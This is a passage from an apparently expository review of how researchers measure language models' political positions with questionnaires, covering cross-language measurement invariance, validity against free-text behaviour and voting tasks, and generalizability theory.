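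The pattern was similar across models. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. This similarity might reflect something the models learned about each language, but it might equally reflect the prompts, since all the models received the same single translation of 1,770 short phrases. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

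The neutral point also has a scaling problem, because it is measured between the passages that the model wrote for and against the position in the same language. If a model argues against immigration more harshly in Greek than in English, an identical neutral passage will seem closer to the favourable side in Greek. In effect, each language has its own unit and zero, but scalar invariance requires them to be the same across languages.

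### A formal test on ability benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, a study of mathematics and general knowledge, compares the rank order of items and, unlike any of these political comparisons, also reports a formal DIF test with anchor items. The study used results from 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from 103 models on part of Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in seven languages.

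The researchers estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language. They chose the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors, and used these to put each language on the English scale. They then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English, correcting for multiple tests.

The test flagged an average of 48.3 percent of the MGSM items and 31.8 percent of the MMLU items. The average shift in difficulty across all tested MGSM items was 1.14 log odds, enough to reduce a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to 24 percent. Swahili had the most flagged items on MMLU (69 percent) and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM (63 percent).

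The study shows that researchers can run an anchored DIF test with about a hundred language models as respondents, but such a test requires substantial assumptions. For example, a shift common to all the Telugu anchors would look like lower ability in Telugu. The test also covers only difficulty, because the items' discriminations agreed too poorly across languages for the researchers to find anchors for them. An item that discriminates less well in translation may therefore appear harder or easier.

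The percentages can't be used to estimate the rate of DIF in political statements, which could have more or less DIF than these benchmarks. A mathematics problem has a correct answer in every language, but no answer key can establish whether a model has understood "The rich are too highly taxed" as intended. Difficulty was somewhat more consistent across languages for science questions than for other subjects, which might mean that culturally specific questions are harder to translate. Models also vary widely in ability, while their political positions tend to cluster, so a hundred models would provide less information about political items than about benchmark questions.

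### Biased measurement or a real difference for users?

A French speaker who asks GPT-5.2 about taxing the rich gets the French answer, whatever the reason for it. The French result has no measurement error if it is used only to describe that answer. Bias becomes a concern when a researcher adds up 18 answers and concludes that GPT-5.2 is further left in French. Users rarely submit PCT propositions, so this conclusion matters to them only if it also holds for the questions they do ask.

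If a shift comes from one translator's choice of words, people who phrase their own questions won't encounter it. Much of the shift in economic scores in Spanish may come from such choices. A tendency to reject statements more often in Spanish would affect users, but unlike a political lean, it would make the model contradict people on both sides more often. GPT-4o's social score in Spanish seems to reflect this tendency at least in part.

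GPT-5.2's move to the left in French is the best candidate for a real political difference. It persisted after a new translation and a rewording, and it occurred on the balanced economic axis, where a habit of disagreeing should have little effect. But even a faithful translation can change what a statement is about. Taxes are higher in France than in the United States, so a model that associates the English statement with American taxes and the French one with French taxes could give different answers while favouring the same tax rate. Another translation would not remove this difference, but naming the country in both versions might.

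The differences between languages also don't seem to reflect the views of the people who speak them. Weeber and colleagues found that the models they tested did not reproduce the differences in political opinion that surveys find between European countries. Amayuelas and colleagues compared their language pattern with measures of cultural values and found that the two matched no better than chance. Changing the language of the prompt would therefore do little to help a company make its model represent each country's public.

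Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest two other sources of real differences. Training text and users may differ between languages, or companies may put more effort into political neutrality in English, the language used in most audits. They can't distinguish these explanations with their data. People who use a chatbot in only one language can't easily notice such a difference, because they never see its answers in other languages.

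## Whether different questionnaires agree, and whether scores predict behaviour

One reply to these doubts is that the left-wing lean doesn't depend on the PCT, since most of the 11 tests in Rozado's 2024 study placed the models left of centre. Different people wrote these tests, using different items and scoring rules, so a flaw in any one test can't explain the overall result.

This argument is stronger if the tests have independent flaws. Suppose each of ten tests has a one-in-four chance of wrongly placing a centrist model on the left. All ten will make this mistake together about once in a million times if their errors are independent, but one time in four if they all have the same flaw.

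Nearly all political tests ask for a label in response to a short statement, and researchers usually give them with the same prompt. A model that picks the respectable answer on one test will probably do so on the next, and Plisiecki and colleagues found a component of roughly this kind across 45 questionnaires. But the tests don't always agree. In Spanish, two models moved right on the PCT but left on the IDRlabs test.

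If 24 models all score left of centre on two tests, the tests agree on the direction of the lean, but their rankings of the models could still be unrelated. In psychometrics, convergent validity requires that two measures of the same attribute correlate, so models further left on one test should also be further left on the other.

Even a high correlation between two questionnaires may come from a shared bias. Suppose that all models have identical politics but differ in a response habit that shifts each model's score by the same amount on both questionnaires, and that this shift has a standard deviation of 1 point across models. If each questionnaire adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the scores will correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

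### Three tests compared

Sakhawat and colleagues compared the PCT with two other online quizzes, 8Values (70 items, four axes) and SapplyValues (46 items, three axes). They report correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the three tests' economic axes. The published p-values imply 70 data points, which matches the part of the study in which seven models took each test under ten prompt wordings, so there were in effect only seven respondents. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored +3.0 on the PCT's economic axis, while the other six scored between -2.5 and -6.3. If the other tests also place Grok on the right, this one outlier can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

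The paper also lists average scores for a larger set of 26 models. Correlations calculated from those averages are lower, and excluding Grok 4, the model furthest to the right, lowers them further.

| Economic axes | Seven models, ten wordings each | 26 models | 25 models, without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT and 8Values | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| PCT and SapplyValues | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The economic axes agree moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53. One test's scores therefore account for 28 percent of the variance in the other's, which is not enough to rank models with similar scores.

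On the social side, the PCT's axis correlated at only 0.03 with the SapplyValues authority axis, but at 0.72 with its axis for cultural progressivism (after reversing signs where necessary). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the PCT's social axis reflects cultural values in language models more than attitudes to authority. But their correlation matrix also suggests another reading, because the PCT's social axis correlated at 0.74 with the civil liberty axis of 8Values (0.82 using the averages for the 26 models). The SapplyValues authority axis differs from both, as its correlation with the 8Values axis was only -0.19. Models that favour civil liberties on 8Values also tend to be culturally progressive (0.73), so these data can't easily separate the two attributes.

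Sakhawat and colleagues call their analysis a multitrait-multimethod comparison. In this design, researchers measure several attributes by several methods and check whether scores for the same attribute agree across methods. Correlations between different attributes measured by the same method show how much the method itself affects the scores. But all three quizzes use the same method, picking a label for a statement, so the comparison can't reveal a bias that comes with that format.

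### Political slant in free text

Measures that don't involve agreeing or disagreeing test the defence better. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, combined three political tests with three measures of free text. It covered 20 chat models, six base models and two fine-tuned models, one left-wing and one right-wing.

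The models wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. For the first measure, Rozado collected 2,000 two-word phrases that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans, and checked whether each model's text was closer to Democratic or Republican usage. For the other two, GPT-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated how positive the comments were about each public figure.

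The chat models leaned left on average on all three measures and on the political tests. This is stronger evidence than another questionnaire would give, because a habit of agreeing with statements can't affect which phrases a model uses in an essay. The phrase measure also has some outside support, since its scores for 48 news outlets, based on a million articles, correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias.

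The three measures are not fully independent, however, because they draw on the same texts and two of them rely on the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge may have a political lean of its own, which would affect whether it rates advice as centrist or left-leaning. The phrase measure may also score a neutral writer as somewhat Democratic. The model trained to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, and Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday language.

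The tests put the base models near the centre, while the measures of their free text showed a mild left-wing lean. Rozado suspects that base models often answer test questions incoherently, which would pull their scores towards the centre, as random answers do on the PCT.

Rozado averaged the four measures to rank the models, with Google's Gemma 1.1 2B as the least biased chat model and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most biased. Measures can be averaged even if they disagree, so the ranking doesn't show that the models furthest left on the tests also wrote the most left-leaning text.

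Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a common cause inside four small models. They fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of each model on six issues, such as immigration and the economy. They identified the neurons (numerical units in the network) whose activity differed between the two versions on every issue, which were about 4 percent of the total.

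When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-wing version into the original model, its free-text answers moved to the right across issues, both on their own questions and on items from the PCT and an IDRlabs test. The activity of these neurons can therefore shift answers to several questionnaires at once, as a latent variable would. But the researchers found the neurons by comparing fine-tuned models, so the neurons may not produce the original model's left-wing answers. GPT-4o-mini again judged the answers and could only choose left or right, so it had to assign even balanced answers to one side.

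OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of political bias in free text in late 2025. These focus largely on whether a model treats opposing sides alike, which is different from its left-right position. A model could score -6 on the PCT's economic axis and still write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax. A good result for even-handedness is therefore compatible with a left-wing profile, which doesn't by itself show that a model will treat conservative users unfairly.

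### Questionnaires and referendums in Switzerland

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gives the clearest example of two political measures that disagree. It tested leading models on the Smartvote questionnaire and on 48 Swiss federal referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main condition, the model read the summary from the official voters' booklet in German and answered yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time, which left eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

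The study ordered six parties from left to right and calculated, for each model, the rank correlation between that order and the model's agreement with each party. A negative correlation means the model agrees more with the left. The average correlation was -0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on Smartvote, but only six points lower with the centre-right FDP. Part of the drop comes from having two answer options instead of four, but that wouldn't explain why the drop was so much larger for the left.

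The study's main explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a model that tends to reject proposals ends up closer to the centre-right whatever its politics. Two models clearly had this tendency, with Grok 4.20 voting yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. Grok rejected proposals at nearly the same rate whether yes was the progressive vote (91 percent) or the conservative one (94 percent). A similar tendency to disagree can distort the PCT's social axis. Because the referendums have their own response bias, they can't serve as the true measure for judging Smartvote.

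The models may also have remembered the results of the votes. GPT-5.4 sided with the actual outcome in 97.9 percent of them. The study argues that memory couldn't explain the shift to the centre, because knowing the outcome doesn't determine which party a vote matches. But a model that followed remembered outcomes would usually match Die Mitte if that party were usually on the winning side, as a centrist party may well be. To test for memorization, the study compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant difference. However, for Llama 4 Maverick, the later period contained only eight votes, and its agreement with the outcomes fell from 75 to 62.5 percent.

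A model's position on Smartvote also didn't predict how far it favoured the left in the referendums (ρ = -0.25, p = 0.55). With eight models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one, roughly -0.8 to 0.55. The models were also very similar to one another on Smartvote, and a narrow range weakens correlations. If a questionnaire correlated at 0.7 with voting among politicians, and models varied a third as much as politicians, the expected correlation among models would be

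(0.7 / 3) / √(1 - 0.7² + (0.7 / 3)²) = 0.31

The evidence that the average pattern changes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Smartvote scores can't predict a model's votes. Also, a model that answers yes or no to a researcher's prompt is still answering a questionnaire, even when the question is about a real law.

### Scores and behaviour in other tasks

Predictive validity requires that scores predict something outside the questionnaire. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this for sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models established scales, one for each topic, and paired each scale with an everyday task.

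| Scale | Task | What counts towards the behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for men and women | Gender-stereotyped wording |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 | Recommending neighbourhoods to people moving house | Better-off areas for white users than for Black users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advising on personal dilemmas | Advice that upholds a value such as care or authority |

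Three correlations between the scales had the same signs as in people, which suggests that the scales work, but none is convincing on its own. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, respect for authority and benevolent sexism at 0.43, and concern for fairness and hostile sexism at -0.37. With 17 models, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

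Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to behave worse in the matching tasks, and the morality scores were at best weakly related to the advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but often used words like "warm" in its letters for women. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not.

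Model size could explain some of the negative correlation for racism. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but to discriminate more in their housing recommendations. A model can only steer Black users towards poorer areas if it has learned which areas are poor. Larger models have probably learned more about neighbourhoods and are also better at identifying the socially acceptable answer to a questionnaire item, so racism scores could fall and housing discrimination could rise with model size without either reflecting a racial attitude.

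Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles from -3 (far left) to +3 (far right), and compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator. On average, the models' ratings were 0.26 points further left than the labels. A left-wing reader who took their own position as neutral would instead rate articles too far right.

None of the political scores significantly predicted the errors examined. For instance, the PCT's economic score was not significantly related to how accurately a model rated articles from right-leaning outlets (p = 0.855). A more direct check, using the published averages, gives a correlation of only 0.02 between the economic score and a model's average error to the left or right. With 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as large as about 0.4 in either direction. The labels are also crude, because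 every article gets its outlet's rating. In addition, a model can recognize slant accurately whatever its own politics.

In an experiment, Debevc and colleagues used personas to change a model's political position and then asked it to classify 13,320 posts as hate speech or not. Although personas can move a PCT score by several points, their effect on the estimated probability of hate speech had a standard deviation of at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Personas therefore change classifications much less than they change questionnaire answers, though an effect of this size could still change how borderline posts are classified.

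Personas had a clearer effect when the models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude towards their subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas all lowered accuracy, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, compared with under 3 points for a centrist persona. Opposite personas lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the loss doesn't follow left-right position and may come from playing any strong political role. The researchers have not yet correlated compass coordinates with performance on the hate-speech task.

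Voting advice is closer to what political profiles are supposed to predict. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with a standard method that picks the party closest to each voter's views, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard method. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke, the main party to the left of the Social Democrats, or BSW, which split from Die Linke. If models steered voters towards their own side, we would expect the reverse from a model with a left-wing profile. The model might have been relying on the parties' size or news coverage instead. For most voters, following its advice would still have led to a party closer to their own views.

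### Invariance and prediction are separate

A questionnaire can have measurement invariance without predicting behaviour, so the weak links to behaviour don't show that these questionnaires lack invariance. For example, a questionnaire could measure the same thing in English and French, such as how a model responds to explicit political statements, even if that attribute had no influence on the model's reference letters or news ratings.

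Conversely, a questionnaire can predict behaviour within each language even if its scores are not comparable across languages. Suppose each point to the right on an English economic questionnaire predicts a 0.5-point increase in how favourably a model writes about tax cuts. A faulty French translation lowers every questionnaire score by 2 points, but the models write the same essays in both languages. The questionnaire would predict the essays equally well within each language, because subtracting 2 from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. But applying the English prediction formula to the French scores would underestimate every model's favourability by 1 point.

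A correlation between scores and behaviour in one language therefore can't show that a score means the same thing in another. If the aim is only to learn how a model writes reference letters or advises voters, it is simpler to test those tasks directly, in the language people will use.

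## What a full invariance test would need, and how much invariance is enough

Only a test of measurement invariance could show that a score means the same thing in two languages, and nobody appears to have published one for a political questionnaire given to language models. Wachter and colleagues came closest with their item response models.

Existing formal tests cover other subjects, such as the mathematics and exam questions in the DIF study. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the nearest example for attitudes or traits, compares people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of "digital twins", a language model's imitations of particular people. Some combinations of model and background information passed the configural step with every item included. Others passed only after the researchers removed items, such as one on openness, and Qwen 3.5 Plus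 failed with one set of background information. Like other tests with personas, this one doesn't show the model's own profile.

### Designing the test

To test whether an economic questionnaire works the same way in English and French, researchers should use a set of different models as respondents, each answering without a persona. Sühr and colleagues point out in their position paper that nobody has settled what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few pre-trained ones. A random sample from that list would mostly contain closely related models, so it would be better to take one or two models from as many developers as possible.

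The models also have to differ politically. Since most chatbots lean the same way, researchers could add models fine-tuned to the left or right, but should leave these out when estimating average positions.

Each proposition needs two versions, one that the left would accept and one that the right would accept, so that a habit of agreeing isn't mistaken for a political position. The propositions should also name a country, because GPT-5.2 might otherwise answer about a different country in each language. Debevc and colleagues recommend varying country and language separately in future experiments. A model would then answer questions about both French and American taxes in both English and French.

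Two translators would independently produce French versions, and others would translate these back into English. Comparing the back-translations with the original reveals a lost negation or a changed subject, but it can miss a change of tone. A French phrase slightly weaker than "strongly agree" may well come back as "strongly agree", so bilingual reviewers should also rate how strong the wording is. The experiment should include both translations and a reworded English version, to show how much scores move when only the wording changes.

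Every model would answer every item in every condition, with each item in its own request. Separate requests would keep the answers independent and could also reduce social desirability bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers to personality items shift towards the socially desirable end, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as items accumulate.

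Only one of the two response modes would include an option to decline. The researchers would model declining separately from political position, as Wachter and colleagues did. With 24 propositions in two versions, two languages, two wordings per language, two response modes and five repetitions, each model would give 1,920 answers. Fifty models would give 96,000, about five times as many as one of Debevc and colleagues' sets of 300 prompts produced.

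Researchers should choose the anchor items before they see any answers. Good anchors leave translators little freedom, for example "The top rate of income tax in France should be above 50 percent". Researchers should choose several so that they can test the anchors too, as Zheng did.

Language models also allow a check that would be hard to do with voters. A researcher can put a detailed list of policy positions in the prompt, ask the model to answer according to it, and compare the answers in the two languages. If the list settles the answer to an item but the model answers differently in French, the item or its translation is suspect. Sühr and colleagues list this ability to intervene on the respondent as an advantage of machine learning over psychology. The check assumes that the model follows the list equally well in both languages, and an item that passes might still work differently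 in the two languages when the model has no list.

### What fifty or a hundred models allow

The standard analysis would be the repeated-measures factor model described earlier. For the PCT's 18 economic items in two languages, the model has 18 loadings and 54 thresholds per language, 18 correlations between the errors of matching items, and one correlation between the two latent positions. That makes 163 parameters before the researcher sets any equal. Under the common rule of thumb of ten respondents per parameter, the analysis would need 1,630 models. Reducing the answers to "agree" and "disagree" would still leave 91 parameters.

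With fifty or a hundred models, it makes more sense to estimate less. One option is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log odds of a right-wing answer = model's position + model's shift in French - item's location - item's shift in French

The regression treats the 18 item shifts as draws from one distribution and estimates its spread, rather than estimating each shift freely. A spread near zero means the French items have kept their positions relative to one another, while a large spread indicates DIF. Because the questionnaire has two versions of each proposition, the researcher can add a term for each model's tendency to agree. The regression is simple, but it assumes that all items have the same discrimination. The researcher also still needs the anchors to separate a shift in all the models from a shift in all the items.

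Leitgöb and colleagues describe a related Bayesian method, approximate invariance, which allows every parameter to differ between conditions but assumes in advance that the differences are small. It suits a questionnaire with many slight flaws better than one with a few bad items. With few respondents, though, the result may depend heavily on how small the researcher assumed the differences to be.

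Small samples also limit which faulty items a researcher can find. Suppose the shift on one item varies between models with a standard deviation of 1.5 log odds, and the researcher corrects for testing 18 items. The table gives the smallest average shift the researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Independent models | Detectable shift (log odds) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.85 |
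| 100 | 0.6 |

These figures assume that the models are unrelated. If fifty models come from ten developers, five from each, and shifts correlate at 0.4 within a developer, the sample is only as informative as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 19, independent models. With a sample that small, the researcher would often miss a shift of 0.8. The researcher should therefore include a term for each developer in the analysis, or calculate uncertainty by resampling whole developers instead of single models.

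Models from different developers can share errors too. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of trained human raters, and combining the models' ratings made them match less closely with how much the pupils learned. In a political questionnaire, an error that all models share would not show up as a difference between them, so testing models from more developers would not reveal it.

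Researchers with few models might compare the loadings by eye or with a similarity coefficient, but the conventional cut-offs for that coefficient are too lenient here. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, found that random factor solutions could exceed 0.85 on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors. It is safer to compare the coefficient with the values obtained after shuffling the answers.

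### Generalizability theory as a feasible alternative

A researcher who can't fit a factor model can still find out how well a ranking of models carries over from one condition to another. Generalizability theory was developed for this kind of problem, and Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to scores produced by language models. The central quantity is

coefficient = model variance / (model variance + error variance / number of conditions)

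Model variance measures how much the models' average scores across conditions differ from one another. Error variance measures how much a condition moves models relative to one another, plus noise between runs. A shift that affects all models equally doesn't count as error, because it leaves their order unchanged. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. With one condition, it roughly equals the expected correlation between the models' scores in two different conditions.

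Levy Yeyati and colleagues report economic scores for five models in English, Spanish and French, which are enough for a worked example. Averaged over the three languages, GPT-3.5 scores -3.35, Mistral Large -5.88, GPT-4o -6.02, Qwen-2.5 -6.17 and GPT-5.2 -6.32. The overall average is -5.55.

The first step is to measure how far apart these averages are. Their squared distances from -5.55 add up to 6.15. Multiplying this sum by 3, the number of languages, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of models, gives a mean square of 4.61.

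The error variance measures how far the 15 scores fall from their expected values. A score's expected value is its model's average plus its language's average, minus the overall average. For GPT-3.5 in French, this is -3.35 + (-5.41) - (-5.55) = -3.21. The actual score is -0.87, so the residual is about 2.3. The squared residuals add up to 15.43, and dividing by the (5 - 1) × (3 - 1) = 8 degrees of freedom gives an error variance of 1.93.

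Error alone would make the five averages differ somewhat, so the calculation subtracts it:

model variance = (4.61 - 1.93) / 3 = 0.89

The coefficients follow directly:

one language: 0.89 / (0.89 + 1.93) = 0.32

three languages: 0.89 / (0.89 + 1.93 / 3) = 0.58

On these estimates, a ranking from one language poorly predicts the ranking in another. Reaching 0.80, a level many researchers consider adequate, would take about nine languages.

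More runs would hardly help. Each score is already an average of four runs, so the published variances between runs imply that noise contributes only about 0.045 of the 1.93. Kishore found a similar pattern in simulated ratings of learners' writing. Repeating one setup five times raised the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

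But five models are far too few to estimate the coefficient precisely. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects, the 95 percent interval for the three-language coefficient runs from 0 to 0.95. The estimate also depends entirely on including GPT-3.5. Without it, the mean square between models is 0.11 and the error variance is 0.40, so the formula gives a negative estimate of the variance between models, which researchers conventionally set to zero. The coefficient is then zero no matter how many languages the study adds.

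The same calculation gives higher values for the social axis, 0.61 for one language and 0.83 for three, but only because GPT-3.5, an outdated model, differs from the four newer ones. Without GPT-3.5, the model variance again falls to zero.

Even with a coefficient of zero, the four newer models' scores support the claim that these models score clearly left of the test's zero, since their economic averages all lie between -6.3 and -5.9. However, the scores can't be used to distinguish the models from one another. A more varied sample would produce a higher coefficient even with the same amount of error. For instance, Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variance across prompt variants, which suggests a coefficient of around 0.9 for their 26 models.

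A claim about distance needs a stricter version, the dependability coefficient, which also counts as error any shift that all models share. On the social axis, the four newer models average -5.69 in English and -7.16 in French. Because of this shared shift, comparing one model's English score with another's French score would be misleading.

Neither coefficient tests measurement invariance or validity. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated language-model raters, and neither the generalizability coefficient nor the agreement with human raters revealed it. Similarly, a model that rejects more statements than others in every language would get a consistently libertarian score on the PCT, and the formula would count this tendency as model variance.

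For a study with a few dozen models, generalizability theory is still the most practical starting point. Kishore advises using six to ten carefully checked prompt wordings, because a variance estimated from three or four is very imprecise.

### The dispute over strictness

Survey researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that failure is often an arithmetic effect of closed answer scales. When countries' averages differ widely, some fall near an end of the scale, which limits how strongly the items can correlate in those countries.

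If half the respondents in one country agree with each of two statements, for example, the correlation between the statements can be as high as 1. If 95 percent in another country agree with the first statement and 60 percent with the second, it can't exceed 0.28. A factor analysis could then find different loadings in the two countries even if everyone understood the statements the same way. Welzel and colleagues add that such failures of invariance don't affect how a measure relates to other variables, which they consider the better test.

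Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answers already deal with the problem of scale ends, because the inclination behind the answers has no upper limit. They also object that checking a measure against other variables assumes its scores are comparable.

Their second objection applies well to language models. Suppose models have the same politics in every language but reject more statements in languages with little training data. Their average social score would then correlate with the amount of training data per language. A researcher who expected this correlation might take it as evidence that the scores are valid, even though it came entirely from the models' tendency to disagree more in some languages.

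Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a position in between. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, they agree with some of the criticism of applying single tools too narrowly, but maintain that a measure that relates to other variables as expected can still be biased. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues stand by their claim and say they have proved it mathematically.

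For political questionnaires in language models, Meuleman and colleagues have the better case on comparing scores. But the warning about scale ends still matters, because models often answer an item almost unanimously. No statistical method can estimate a loading for an item on which every model gives the same answer, and a near-unanimous item provides very little information for estimating one. If metric invariance fails because of such items, that is weak evidence that models interpret them differently.

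### How much bias is tolerable?

Data on people suggest that scales often fail strict invariance without changing the main conclusions. Among American and Dutch respondents, all 35 scales, which measured 28 psychological constructs, had items that worked differently depending on respondents' political ideology or how extreme it was. On the American Social Dominance Orientation scale, which looked the most promising in the factor analysis of language models, 11 of the 12 items worked differently by ideology. For right-wing authoritarianism, 16 of the 20 items did.

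Adjusting for these differences reduced the estimated effect of ideology on right-wing authoritarianism by 13 percent, from 4.16 to 3.61. The adjustment changed whether the left-right difference was statistically significant on only two of the 35 scales, partly because the item differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The adjustment is uncertain for scales where most items are faulty, because the method used the other items as anchors.

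A 13 percent error hardly matters when comparing groups as far apart in authoritarianism as liberals and conservatives, but language models without personas are often much closer together. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, the average economic shift between English and Spanish is only 11 percent of the full range of scores across models, languages and runs. That is still 1.4 times the average distance between two models in English, so the shift matters far more for ranking the models than for placing them on the left.

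No single cut-off for a fall in CFI can therefore decide whether a political questionnaire is good enough. Researchers should decide in advance how many points of bias their claim can tolerate. For example, someone who wants to rank two models whose scores differ by 0.6 points might allow up to 0.2 points of bias in that difference. The study would then have to show that the whole confidence interval for the bias lies within that limit, not just that a test for bias is non-significant. Leitgöb and colleagues note that simulations can show how much bias a given violation produces, which would help researchers set the limit and choose the sample size.

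### Should human questionnaires be replaced?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests calibrated on people and develop tests specifically for AI. They propose starting from how models actually differ in behaviour. In politics, these differences might include how readily a model takes sides, how much its answers change when users reveal their own politics, and whether it gives equal help with left-wing and right-wing requests, none of which the PCT measures.

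The argument is convincing for claims about an underlying ideology but weaker for claims about the answers themselves. A statement such as "under this prompt, the model agreed with the Greens on 28 of 38 propositions" doesn't require a latent variable, and the political meaning of the propositions doesn't depend on who answers them.

Sühr and colleagues also discuss the defence that existing benchmarks can rank models reliably even if the scores don't measure intelligence. In image recognition, for instance, accuracy scores changed when researchers recreated the test sets, but the rankings stayed the same. But Sühr and colleagues point out that rankings are only stable among models trained on the same data. Chatbots from competing companies don't meet that condition, and the order of the five models on the PCT changes with the language, so the defence offers little support for political rankings.

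A new questionnaire designed for AI would not automatically be invariant, and testing it would still require translations, anchors and a varied sample of models. It might not predict behaviour either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do, even with a questionnaire made for language models.

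Models improve so quickly that item parameters estimated on those of 2026 may no longer hold for those of 2027, a problem test designers rarely face with people. Companies also often withdraw old models, but anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can test it again later. If researchers include the same open models in every new round, they can check whether a revised questionnaire still gives those models the same scores before using it to compare newer ones.
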